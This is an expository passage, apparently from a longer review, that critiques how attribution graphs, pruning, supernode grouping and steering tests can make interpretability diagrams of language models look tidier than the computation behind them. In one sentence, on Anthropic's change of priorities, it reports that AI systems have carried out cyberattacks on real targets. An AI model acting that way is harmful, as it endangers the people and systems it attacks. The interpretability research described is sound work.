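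It is also hard to tell how specific the effects are. Doubling a cluster raised the rate of harmful advice above 28 per cent in 17 cases out of 20. This may mean that almost any disturbance makes harmful advice more likely, or that the original estimate happened to be low. Steering random sets of the same number of neurons would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published results don't include that comparison. Removing "pills safety redirect" also increased the share of incoherent responses from 5 to 21 per cent, though its effect on harmful advice is still far larger than that of most other clusters.

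### Labels and the number of clusters

To label a cluster, ADAG first averages its members' profiles. One language model writes candidate descriptions of the average, and another tries to predict the average from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions, and a third model shortens the results to a few words. In a test on eight hand-made groups, predictions from automatic descriptions of output effects had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.65 for a human expert's descriptions. For descriptions of inputs, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.78 respectively.

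A high score shows that the description fits the cluster's average, but individual members may differ from that average. The two neurons in the earlier example contribute +3 and −1 to the right answer, so their average contribution is +1. The description "slightly promotes the right answer" would get the highest possible score, although it is wrong about the second neuron and understates the first neuron's effect.

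The final labels can also change while the clusters stay the same. Arora and colleagues label one cluster "not factual city answers" in their steering results and "not Phoenix Arizona" in their list of descriptions. In the larger Qwen3 32B model, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" lowers "Austin" to 1 per cent on the question about Dallas. In the text, they call this cluster a broad group for capitals, which describes its effect much better than the label does.

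The number of clusters affects all these results, and Arora and colleagues chose it by hand: 64 for capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition. With fewer clusters, ADAG merges neurons it would otherwise separate, and with more, it may split one mechanism into parts that look unimportant when removed individually. On the problem 18 + 24, removing or doubling any one cluster left 42 as the top answer. The remaining clusters may have been enough to produce it, as with the backup heads. The published steering experiments use only one number of clusters for each task. Repeating them with several would show which effects depend on that choice.

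## Why a grouped diagram can look clearer than the computation

When researchers prepare a figure for publication, they decide how to cluster features, which ones to show, what to call them and which arrows to draw. Each choice makes the figure easier to read but can leave out something the model used to reach its answer.

### What pruning removes

The acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" has about eight tokens, and the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model averages 88 active features per token, so the full graph should contain roughly 700 features, in addition to the input tokens, reconstruction errors and candidate outputs. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

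The graph may already be simpler than the model at this stage. In the "Copenhagen" example, the cross-layer transcoder shortened a seven-step chain. The graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer also shows "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the model does work this way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

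Something similar may happen with numbers. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup-table features for particular pairs of inputs. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not geometry, so it can match the model's answers while breaking up the helix.

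Pruning then removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer. The algorithm replaces each edge with its absolute value and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the total influence of one node on another is an entry in

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

where I is the identity matrix. This adds up the strengths of all the paths between the two nodes, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. For example, a feature might supply half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40 per cent of the input to the answer's logit. The first feature's influence by that path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

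The pruning algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The table shows how the threshold affected the graph for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

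| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17. Each of the 181 removed nodes contributes less than 0.001 to that drop on average, so it is hard to object to removing any particular one. But their combined effect is larger than that of the next 28 nodes, whose removal lowers completeness by 0.12. The remaining 27-node graph is small enough to read in one sitting, but it leaves more than 40 per cent of the relevant input unexplained.

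### Completeness and error nodes

Even an unpruned graph has a completeness below 1, because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The graph represents the missing part of each output as an error node. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past one.

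To see how the score works, suppose that the answer's logit gets 80 per cent of its input from a feature F and 20 per cent from an error node. F gets half its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. Completeness is the average share of input that comes from something other than an error node, with each node weighted by its influence on the answer. The logit has a weight of 1 and F a weight of 0.8, so

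completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the replacement score, which counts only the influence that can be traced all the way from the input tokens to the answer. In this example, it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Completeness and replacement scores can differ widely in practice. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", graphs from the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

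Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes hide the important parts of the graph in many cases. In one example, a user asked in partly scrambled letters for a malicious office macro, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the features behind the refusal. Successful case studies therefore come disproportionately from prompts that the transcoder handles well.

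When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too. This fairly penalizes the graph for what is missing, but the score ignores whether the missing effects raised or lowered the output. Suppose the remaining nodes add 7 to a logit and the removed nodes lower it by 3. The remaining nodes account for 70 per cent of the absolute input, and the total is 4. If the removed nodes had added 3 instead, the share would still be 70 per cent, but the total would be 10.

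The procedure that Lindsey and colleagues use to calculate replacement scores can also let opposing features be removed without lowering the score. When they remove a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, and only then take absolute values. Suppose a graph keeps a feature that contributes +4 to the logit and drops two features from the same layer and position that contribute +3 and −3. These cancel inside the error node, so the input to the logit counts as fully explained. If the calculation took absolute values first, the remaining feature would account for only 4 out of 10. Two features would have to cancel at every node they affect to go completely uncounted, but partial cancellation also raises the score.

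### From the pruned graph to the figure

After pruning, researchers choose which part of the graph to show. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether this part is sufficient to produce the answer, because they often omit features that are necessary but uninteresting. On an addition problem, for instance, they may leave out features indicating that the text is a maths problem. A reader can find a completeness score for the pruned graph, but not for the figure made from it.

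The more serious risk is that researchers leave out features because they don't fit the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues describe a study by the interpretability company Goodfire of how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Any number above 11 is a sensible continuation. Some features promote larger numbers only after particular years, and others promote them whatever the year is. Another feature promotes even numbers after an odd one, which doesn't help with this task. Leaving that feature out of a box labelled "say a larger year" would make the figure tidier, but it would also make the model seem more rational than it is.

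Researchers then merge the features and name the groups. The names lose information because, as Ameisen and colleagues concede, people's interpretations of features are usually much too coarse to match when the features are active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's survey, describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. A diagram for a single prompt about God would not show the difference.

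Researchers also choose which arrows to draw. In the acronym graph, every group has a direct edge to the answer in addition to the chain of steps described earlier. In explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the researchers say they left out a direct path to the letter "B" and features that promote "B" for simplicity. The acronym graph also shows the word "National" having very little influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that this word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which their method doesn't record. A missing arrow can therefore mean that the effect is small, that the researchers left it out, or that their method can't detect it.

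To calculate the number on an arrow, Ameisen and colleagues average over the members of the target group, giving more weight to those that get more of their input from outside the group. Suppose one member gets all its input from outside, including 6 units from the source group, and another gets a tenth of its input from outside, including 0.6 units from the source group. The weighted average is 5.5, while the plain average is 3.3. This weighting makes sense if the second member gets most of its input from the first, but the diagram then shows a strong link to the whole group and hides the step between its members.

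Ameisen and colleagues call their case studies "necessarily simplified stories", even compared with the limited understanding the full graphs provide.

### Why coarse tests favour a tidy account

Steering experiments are meant to show when a diagram is too simple, but Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as very coarse. They usually changed every feature in a supernode at once and checked whether later groups and the answer changed in the expected direction. They also tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

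Such a test hides what individual members do, and it is also easy to pass because it checks only the direction of the effect. If a figure shows one group raising an answer's logit by 3 but leaves out other features that raise it by 7, removing the group will still lower the logit, so the figure will pass the test despite the omission.

Choosing the layers with the largest effect makes any group look more important. If a group has no real effect and a researcher makes ten independent measurements that vary randomly around zero, the largest will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Measurements from overlapping ranges of layers are not independent, so the bias will be smaller, but it always exaggerates the group's effect. Researchers still have a legitimate reason to search across layers, because features in a cross-layer transcoder affect many layers and no single range captures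 their whole effect. A fair comparison would run the same search on random groups.

A strong intervention can also make a group look more important than it is. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only incompletely. If an answer leads its rival by 10 logits and the group in the figure supplies 3 of them, removing the group leaves a lead of 7. Setting the group to minus three times its original value changes the lead to 7 − 9 = −2, if the effects add, and the model gives the rival answer. A reader who sees this change may conclude that the group was responsible for the original answer, when other features supplied most of its lead.

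The researchers also ran more demanding tests, with mixed results. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is good evidence that the graph identifies the features that matter, but both quantities ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph gets the direction of the effects right.

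Another test made the same change in the original 18-layer model and in the replacement model that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over later layers, the replacement's effects gradually diverged in direction from the original's, and their size could be badly wrong. A chain of several arrows in a figure therefore deserves less confidence than a single arrow.

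In these tests, larger transcoders produced features that were easier to interpret, and they reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. However, the largest ones seemed slightly worse than smaller ones at predicting the effects of changes. The difference is too small to show that clearer features are generally less faithful, but it does mean that researchers can't assume a more readable graph is also more accurate.

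### When a language model forms the groups

When a language model does the grouping, some of these unwritten choices become written instructions. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group the features in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and reviews the result. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

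Under the instructions, the language model should produce a "cohesive" graph that highlights the main meaning of the prompt. It should leave weak, isolated or noisy features ungrouped, along with most grammar features, and each group should feel connected to at least one other. If two groups play the same role and "tell the same part of the story", it should merge them unless keeping them apart would help the reader. The model can see the prompt and the three most likely next tokens throughout, so it has the outputs the graph should lead to while it groups the features.

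These instructions are sensible for making a readable figure, but they favour coherence whether or not the model's computation is coherent. An isolated feature with a real effect is likely to be left out of the figure. In the 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues compared with human annotations, the final review reduced the average number of grouped features from 250 to 208 and the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3. Graphs pruned this lightly have about 585 features, so roughly two thirds of the features belong to no group.

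One rule helps prevent inhibitory members from being hidden. The language model must never merge a group called "suppress X" with a group called "X", because they have opposite causal roles. It may combine several groups that suppress the same thing.

The rule works only if the descriptions mention suppression. The instructions treat the passages that activate a feature as the main evidence, and the pipeline ignores the edges between features. Suppose a feature responds to "Dallas" and inhibits a "say Austin" feature without directly lowering the logit of "Austin". Neither the passages nor the list of suppressed tokens would show the inhibition, and the pipeline would probably put the feature in the "Dallas" group. Even when the description mentions suppression, the label may not. In the graph for the question about Dallas, one feature promotes "governor" and suppresses words about federal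 or national government, but its label is just "say 'governor'".

To test the method, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". Half require the model to identify a state on the way to the answer, and half a country. The method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the language model didn't group them, and in the third the graph contained no relevant features. Setting the recovered groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly.

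This result is impressive for such a simple method. It shows that the groups usually exist and have an effect in the expected direction, but not that every member belongs in its group. The task also suits the method unusually well, because GPT-5 mini can use the fact that Birmingham is in Alabama to identify an "Alabama" feature as a step in the reasoning, however small the feature's effect is.

Arithmetic is harder because the intermediate steps don't have familiar names. Patel and colleagues ran the method on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the 1,885 resulting groups by their names. It judged that 65 per cent described surface tokens, such as a particular digit, and 29 per cent promoted numbers in general. Only 12 names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. The figures showed no sign of the separate pathways for the final digit and the approximate size of the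 sum. Much of the evidence for those pathways comes from other models, and Gemma may add differently, but names like "plus signs" and "year digits" would poorly explain how any model adds.

### What label-matching scores measure

The arithmetic groups still scored well on the tests that Patel and colleagues used to compare their method with human annotation. In the first test, a language model receives a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In the second, it receives ten passages and must pick the five that activate members of the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

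| How the groups were formed | Features identified | Passages identified | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| By language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| By language model, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 |
| By language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Expected from guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

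The first test favours the language model's groups, making them seem much better than people's. The model formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group resemble one another. People may have grouped features using information that isn't in the descriptions, such as the features' edges. On the second test, which uses the original passages, the difference almost disappears. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead of GPT-5 mini, the human groups scored slightly higher on this second test, with 72.0 per cent against 70.9.

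The wrong options are drawn from the ungrouped features, so a method can also raise its score by discarding features that don't fit its groups. People grouped about 34 features per graph, and the ones they left out probably included many that would have fitted their groups well. When the language model considers every feature, it leaves out only those it judged irrelevant, which are easier to tell apart from the group members. This may explain why its score on the first test stays between 80 and 84 per cent when it considers the top 50 to 200 features, then rises to 93 per cent when it considers them all.

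On 20 arithmetic graphs, the groups scored 87 per cent for features and 70 per cent for passages. A group called "plus signs" can score well because its members respond to plus signs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

The scores also don't measure how a group's features affect the answer, so a judge could match every passage to a "Dallas" group correctly even if half its features lowered the logit of "Austin". The scores don't penalise a method for leaving out an important feature either, because that feature becomes one of the wrong options.

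### The case for simplified diagrams

People who use attribution graphs generally present them as a source of hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues compare the graphs to the observations that precede a theory in biology, such as the cataloguing of finches' beaks. A hypothesis can omit details because later experiments can correct it. Patel and colleagues take the same view. They point out that attribution graphs first suggested that a model plans rhymes when writing poetry, and that other researchers then studied this planning in detail.

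They also show how simplification helps with exploration. They used their method to annotate graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had another language model score the graphs for signs of interesting structure. People then examined the ten graphs selected this way, and two seemed interesting. One was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph contained groups of features about rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the features may reflect what it was about to write. Annotating all 1,000 graphs by hand would have been impractical, since each takes one to two hours.

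A more general defence of grouping is that every explanation leaves out detail. A complete list of 700 features and their connections would be accurate, but the reader would still have to work out the explanation. Biologists describe organisms in terms of molecules, cells or populations depending on what they want to know, and Lindsey and colleagues expect that research on language models will need several levels of description too. Ameisen and colleagues publish interactive versions of their graphs, so a reader who doubts a box can inspect the features inside it.

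Readers also often need only a few parts because they want to know why the model gave one answer and not another. Features for "this is a maths problem" help produce both 95 and 94, so they don't explain the choice between them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and leaving out the features active on all of them. They also argue against keeping only the strictly necessary parts, because when several mechanisms support an answer in parallel, none may be necessary even though all belong in the explanation.

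These are good reasons to simplify a diagram, but readers still need to know how much was left out. Researchers could show this by calculating the completeness of the published figure, counting every omitted feature as an error, with the same method they already use to score pruned graphs. A low score wouldn't invalidate a figure meant to illustrate one mechanism among several, but it would discourage readers from taking the figure for the whole explanation.

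Defending a grouped diagram as a source of hypotheses has a similar limit. This defense works well when the diagram prompts new experiments, but less well when the diagram is the final result and its only test was so coarse that many different explanations would have passed it.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Research priorities have recently shifted toward useful explanations over complete ones. Smith (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and judges its progress by empirical results. By this standard, a simple diagram is good enough if it leads to a correct prediction or a successful repair, whatever it omits.

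Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could affect AI safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. One reason is relevant to grouped diagrams, although Lindsey doesn't present the change as a verdict on them. AI systems have engaged in unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real targets, and the team sees a growing need to investigate the causes and explain them clearly to the public.

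This makes readable explanations more valuable and misleading ones more harmful. A researcher can open the interactive graph and look for missing features, but most of the public will see only the figure. If the figure shows only one cause of an incident and leaves out several weak contributors, a repair based on it may remove that cause and leave the behaviour largely intact. Lindsey and colleagues had already listed as an open question which uses precise explanations matter for.

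Others argue that the problem starts earlier, when researchers study a transcoder's features instead of the model's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. On this account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started with one pattern and then came to respond to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

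Anyone who looks hard for a single meaning may find one that isn't there, and an over-tidy label on a supernode carries the same risk. But some of Cammarata's interpretations can be checked. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses that looked random. When Cammarata decoded them, they contained words with "pr". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work a solid contribution but thinks its importance has been overstated in places. In particular, the estimate of 90 per cent is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent.

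Using neurons would eliminate reconstruction errors, but researchers would still have to select, merge and name the contributors. Patel and colleagues tried this by running their method on neurons for the same 100 questions about capitals. It put only 21.6 per cent of the most influential neurons into groups, compared with 60.2 per cent of the transcoder features, so the boxes in a figure made this way would omit nearly four fifths of those neurons. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. Alternatively, Gemma-2-2B may be too small to have the narrow neurons that Cammarata describes in larger models, or five passages may be too few to recognise what a neuron does.

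## Tests of whether a group acts as a unit

A common way to validate a diagram is to multiply a whole supernode by one number. This keeps the supernode's members in fixed proportion, so it can't show whether they are interchangeable. Six other tests give more information, and they are listed roughly in order of increasing compute. The first two need a few extra runs of the model per prompt, while the last repeats the others on new prompts.

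### Removing members singly, by sign and together

The cheapest test is to remove each member alone, then all those that raise the output, then all those that lower it, and finally the whole group. A group of five needs eight altered runs per prompt. The researcher then calculates

interaction = joint effect − sum of the single effects

An interaction near zero means the members act independently, but they may still push the output in opposite directions. If three members contribute +3, +1 and −2, removing them together lowers the output by 2, exactly the sum of their individual effects. This is why the researcher also removes the positive and negative members separately, which revealed the writers and cancellers in Pythia-410M.

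A large interaction between a group's members is evidence against treating their separate scores as shares of the group's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven heads from GPT-2 small, the name movers and backup heads, on the task with Mary and John. Removing them one at a time lowered the margin of 2.57 by amounts that summed to 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

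The sign of the interaction depends on how the members combine. In this table, the output is 1 when both members are present, and each entry is the fall in output.

| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds one half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Researchers use "redundancy" for opposite results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses it when the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, as in the first row. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses it when the joint effect is less than that sum, as in the second row, because the single effects then overlap. A paper should therefore report the numbers as well as the term.

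The first row also shows that removing members one at a time can miss both members of a pair. Restoring members one at a time in a run on an altered prompt would find that pair but miss the one in the second row. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this for circuits built from these three kinds of combination, so it is worth testing by both removal and restoration.

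Some papers divide the interaction by the expected effect, but this ratio can be misleading when the expected effect is small. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the largest ratio, 0.678, came from an interaction of 0.122 and an expected effect of 0.180. The only interaction reported there as clear was −1.806, with a ratio of −0.237. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) divides by the sum of the absolute single effects, so effects of opposite sign don't cancel in the denominator. This ratio is still unstable if both effects are tiny, so the raw difference should be reported with it.

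Even the sign of a member's effect can depend on components outside the group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of one backup head in GPT-2 small changed from −0.36 to +0.24 when they removed the name movers. Removing head 8.6, which helps direct the name movers' attention, halved the harm done by both negative name movers.

### Moving activation between members

Removing a member shows how much it contributed, which depends on both its activation and its effect per unit of activation. A member with an activation of 4 and an effect of 1 per unit contributes 4, and so does a member with an activation of 2 and an effect of 2 per unit. A researcher can compare their effects per unit by moving activation from one member to the other while keeping the total constant.

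Swapping the activations of a two-member group changes (4, 2) to (2, 4). If both members have an effect of 1 per unit of activation, the output is 4 + 2 = 6 before the swap and 2 + 4 = 6 after it. If their effects are 2 and −1, the output falls from 8 − 2 = 6 to 4 − 4 = 0. Doubling the original activations would give 12 in either case, so steering the whole group could not distinguish the two cases.

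In general, moving an amount δ from member i to member j changes the output by

(bⱼ − bᵢ) × δ

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the effects per unit. In the second case this is (−1 − 2) × 2 = −6. Any change clearly larger than the measurement error counts against the group, because it violates the equal-effects condition. If the effects are linear, comparing every member with the same partner is enough, which takes four swaps for a group of five.

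Swapping two equal activations changes nothing, so a test on a group at (3, 3) has to shift them instead, for example to (1, 5), which keeps the total at 6. The total also depends on how each feature is scaled. If a transcoder doubled a feature's activation and halved its output vector, the feature's effect on the model would stay the same but the group's total would change. Researchers should first put the features on a common scale, for example by giving all their output vectors the same length, and say which scale they used.

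If the swap measures only the final logit, it can't detect whether features act through different routes. The earlier features A and B, which act through P and Q, would pass because each adds 2 to the logit per unit. Recording P and Q during the swap would reveal the difference.

### Removing subsets from the circuit and the model

A group can pass both tests even though the diagram omits other components that do the same job. Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks for such omissions by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model. For a grouped diagram, the circuit is everything the diagram includes, with average activations in place of the rest. A large difference in performance between the circuit and the full model after the removal suggests that the diagram is incomplete.

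The result depends heavily on which subsets the researcher removes. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets of their 26 heads and then whole classes of heads, and every gap was small. They then built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, which produced the gap of 3.09 described earlier. The resulting subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

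Tests on random subsets can miss a large gap. Suppose the gap appears only when six particular heads are all missing. A random subset of heads to remove, which includes each head with probability ½, will contain all six one time in 64, so ten such subsets have only about a 15 per cent chance of revealing the gap.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. With nothing further removed, its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but a targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Random and whole-class removals can therefore identify a poor explanation, but passing those tests is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

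A researcher can test every subset of a small enough group. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for all 1,024 subsets of ten heads on the same task. Three of the heads, including the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, had almost no effect when removed alone but mattered in combination with others.

None of these removals tests the labels. A circuit gets the same completeness score whatever its groups are called.

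### Resampling within the group

If a group represents "Texas", replacing its activations on a prompt about Dallas with its activations on a prompt about Houston should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a general test based on this idea. If a part of the model has a meaning under the explanation being tested, the researcher replaces its activation with one from another input for which the meaning is the same. If the part is irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement can come from any input. The researcher makes all the replacements at once, working back from the output, and a fall in performance counts against the explanation.

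A substitution test of a supernode measures different things depending on whether the members' replacement values come from one prompt or several. Taking them all from the same Houston prompt tests whether the group as a whole carries "Texas". Taking each from a different Texas prompt also tests whether the members can vary independently, which is closer to what drawing the group as a single box implies.

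Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Scores were scaled so that 100 per cent is the model's original performance and 0 per cent is the result with shuffled labels. Two partial explanations scored 88 and 84 per cent, but combining them into one more specific explanation lowered the score to 72 per cent. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the usual simple account scored 35 per cent and a more complicated one scored 86 per cent. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that few researchers had adopted the method, partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve.

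A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing if its errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives a small example in which the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The model returns the first bit, and a researcher wrongly claims that it returns the second. This claim implies that the first bit is irrelevant, so the test replaces it with a randomly chosen value.

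| Input | Right answer | Model's error | Average error after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error changes on every input, yet the average stays at 0.5, so the false claim gets a perfect score.

This model does no better than chance, but the same thing can happen in a better one. In the second example, a model adds up a list of numbers and always gives an answer 2 too high, whereas random labels would give an average error of 6. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the false claim is that the model ignores it. Replacing that number at random makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2. Comparing the errors input by input would expose the false claim, as would averaging the squared errors, because that average rises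 from 4 to 6.

Inhibitory members can produce the same kind of false pass. Suppose a model's components contribute +3, +2 and −2 to the right answer, for a total of 3, and an explanation includes only the first. Resampling the other two removes their useful information, so both contributions average about zero and the total is still 3. Redwood Research cites the negative name movers as a real case where leaving out inhibition could make an incomplete explanation look complete.

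Resampling members separately can also improve the model's performance even if the explanation being tested is wrong. If two members always add the same unhelpful +1 or −1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them independently reduces the variance to 2, and the model does better because its output is less noisy.

### Matched groups in the probe-prompting study

A group's large effect means little unless other groups of similar size and strength have smaller effects. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compares its groups with two kinds of control on Gemma-2-2B. In its method, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and the method records where each feature is most active on them. Fixed rules then give each feature a role and a name, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and features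 with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas question, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For example, they took a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, suppressed the Indiana features and amplified the Minnesota ones. This swap succeeded if the model then answered Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. The other swaps involved the writers of books containing particular characters, the founders of companies that make particular products, and the first names of painters. The conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596 swap interventions, while the paper reports 44,596.

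Each domain had three kinds of concept, such as city, state and capital. For each pair, the researchers tried all seven combinations of these kinds and counted the best result. They also searched for a better steering strength when a swap failed. One control used random features, matched for number and layer, and took the best of three draws. The other control used the features with the most influence in the graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. The fourth column of this table gives the success rate of the best single combination in each domain, at the default strength.

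| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | One combination for all pairs | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

There were seven combinations of the labelled groups to try, but only one set of features in the influence-matched control. A single combination still did far better than either control in the first three domains, so the extra attempts can't explain most of the difference there. The evidence is much weaker for paintings. On the 56 pairs tested both ways, the labelled groups succeeded on 16.1 per cent and the influential features on 7.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The paired comparison for products is also unclear, because the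 reported total is 132 pairs but the percentages fit a total of 90.

The random features match the group in number and layers but not in influence, and the influential features match its total influence but are fewer in number. A stronger control would use random features that match the group in number and have similar individual influence.

At the default strength, the random features removed the original answer in 74 to 88 per cent of cases, more often than the labelled groups did in every domain except US states. The disappearance of an answer when a group is suppressed is therefore poor evidence on its own for the group's label, and making a particular new answer appear is a much harder test.

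Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus, using only the "company" features. But the model produced "Rift", the name of an Oculus product, so the features labeled "company" seem to represent the product instead.

The results are also evidence against treating all the features about one entity as a unit. In the books domain, amplifying the features for the book and its author worked on 66.7 per cent of pairs, but adding the features for the character reduced this to 5.6 per cent. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the character features encode the model's input, while the book and author features encode the output it should produce.

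They compared their groups with hand-made ones for the Dallas graph, using Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made ones for 38. However, the automatic groups amplified 96.5 features on average, compared with only four for the hand-made ones, and many of the 96.5 may contribute little to the swap. The test could also have missed members that oppose one another, because it changed every amplified feature by the same factor.

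### A cluster whose removal helped the model

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether groups of attention heads that are active together support the model's predictions. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on any one token and whether this was above the head's median. Xu then grouped heads whose focus rose and fell together into clusters, chose a promising cluster, set its outputs to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size. The cluster passes this test, which Xu calls closure, only if removing it harms predictions more than removing random heads does.

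The five tests used three models with about a billion active parameters, on ordinary text and on synthetic sequences. The table gives the change in loss, with the average and standard deviation for the random sets.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
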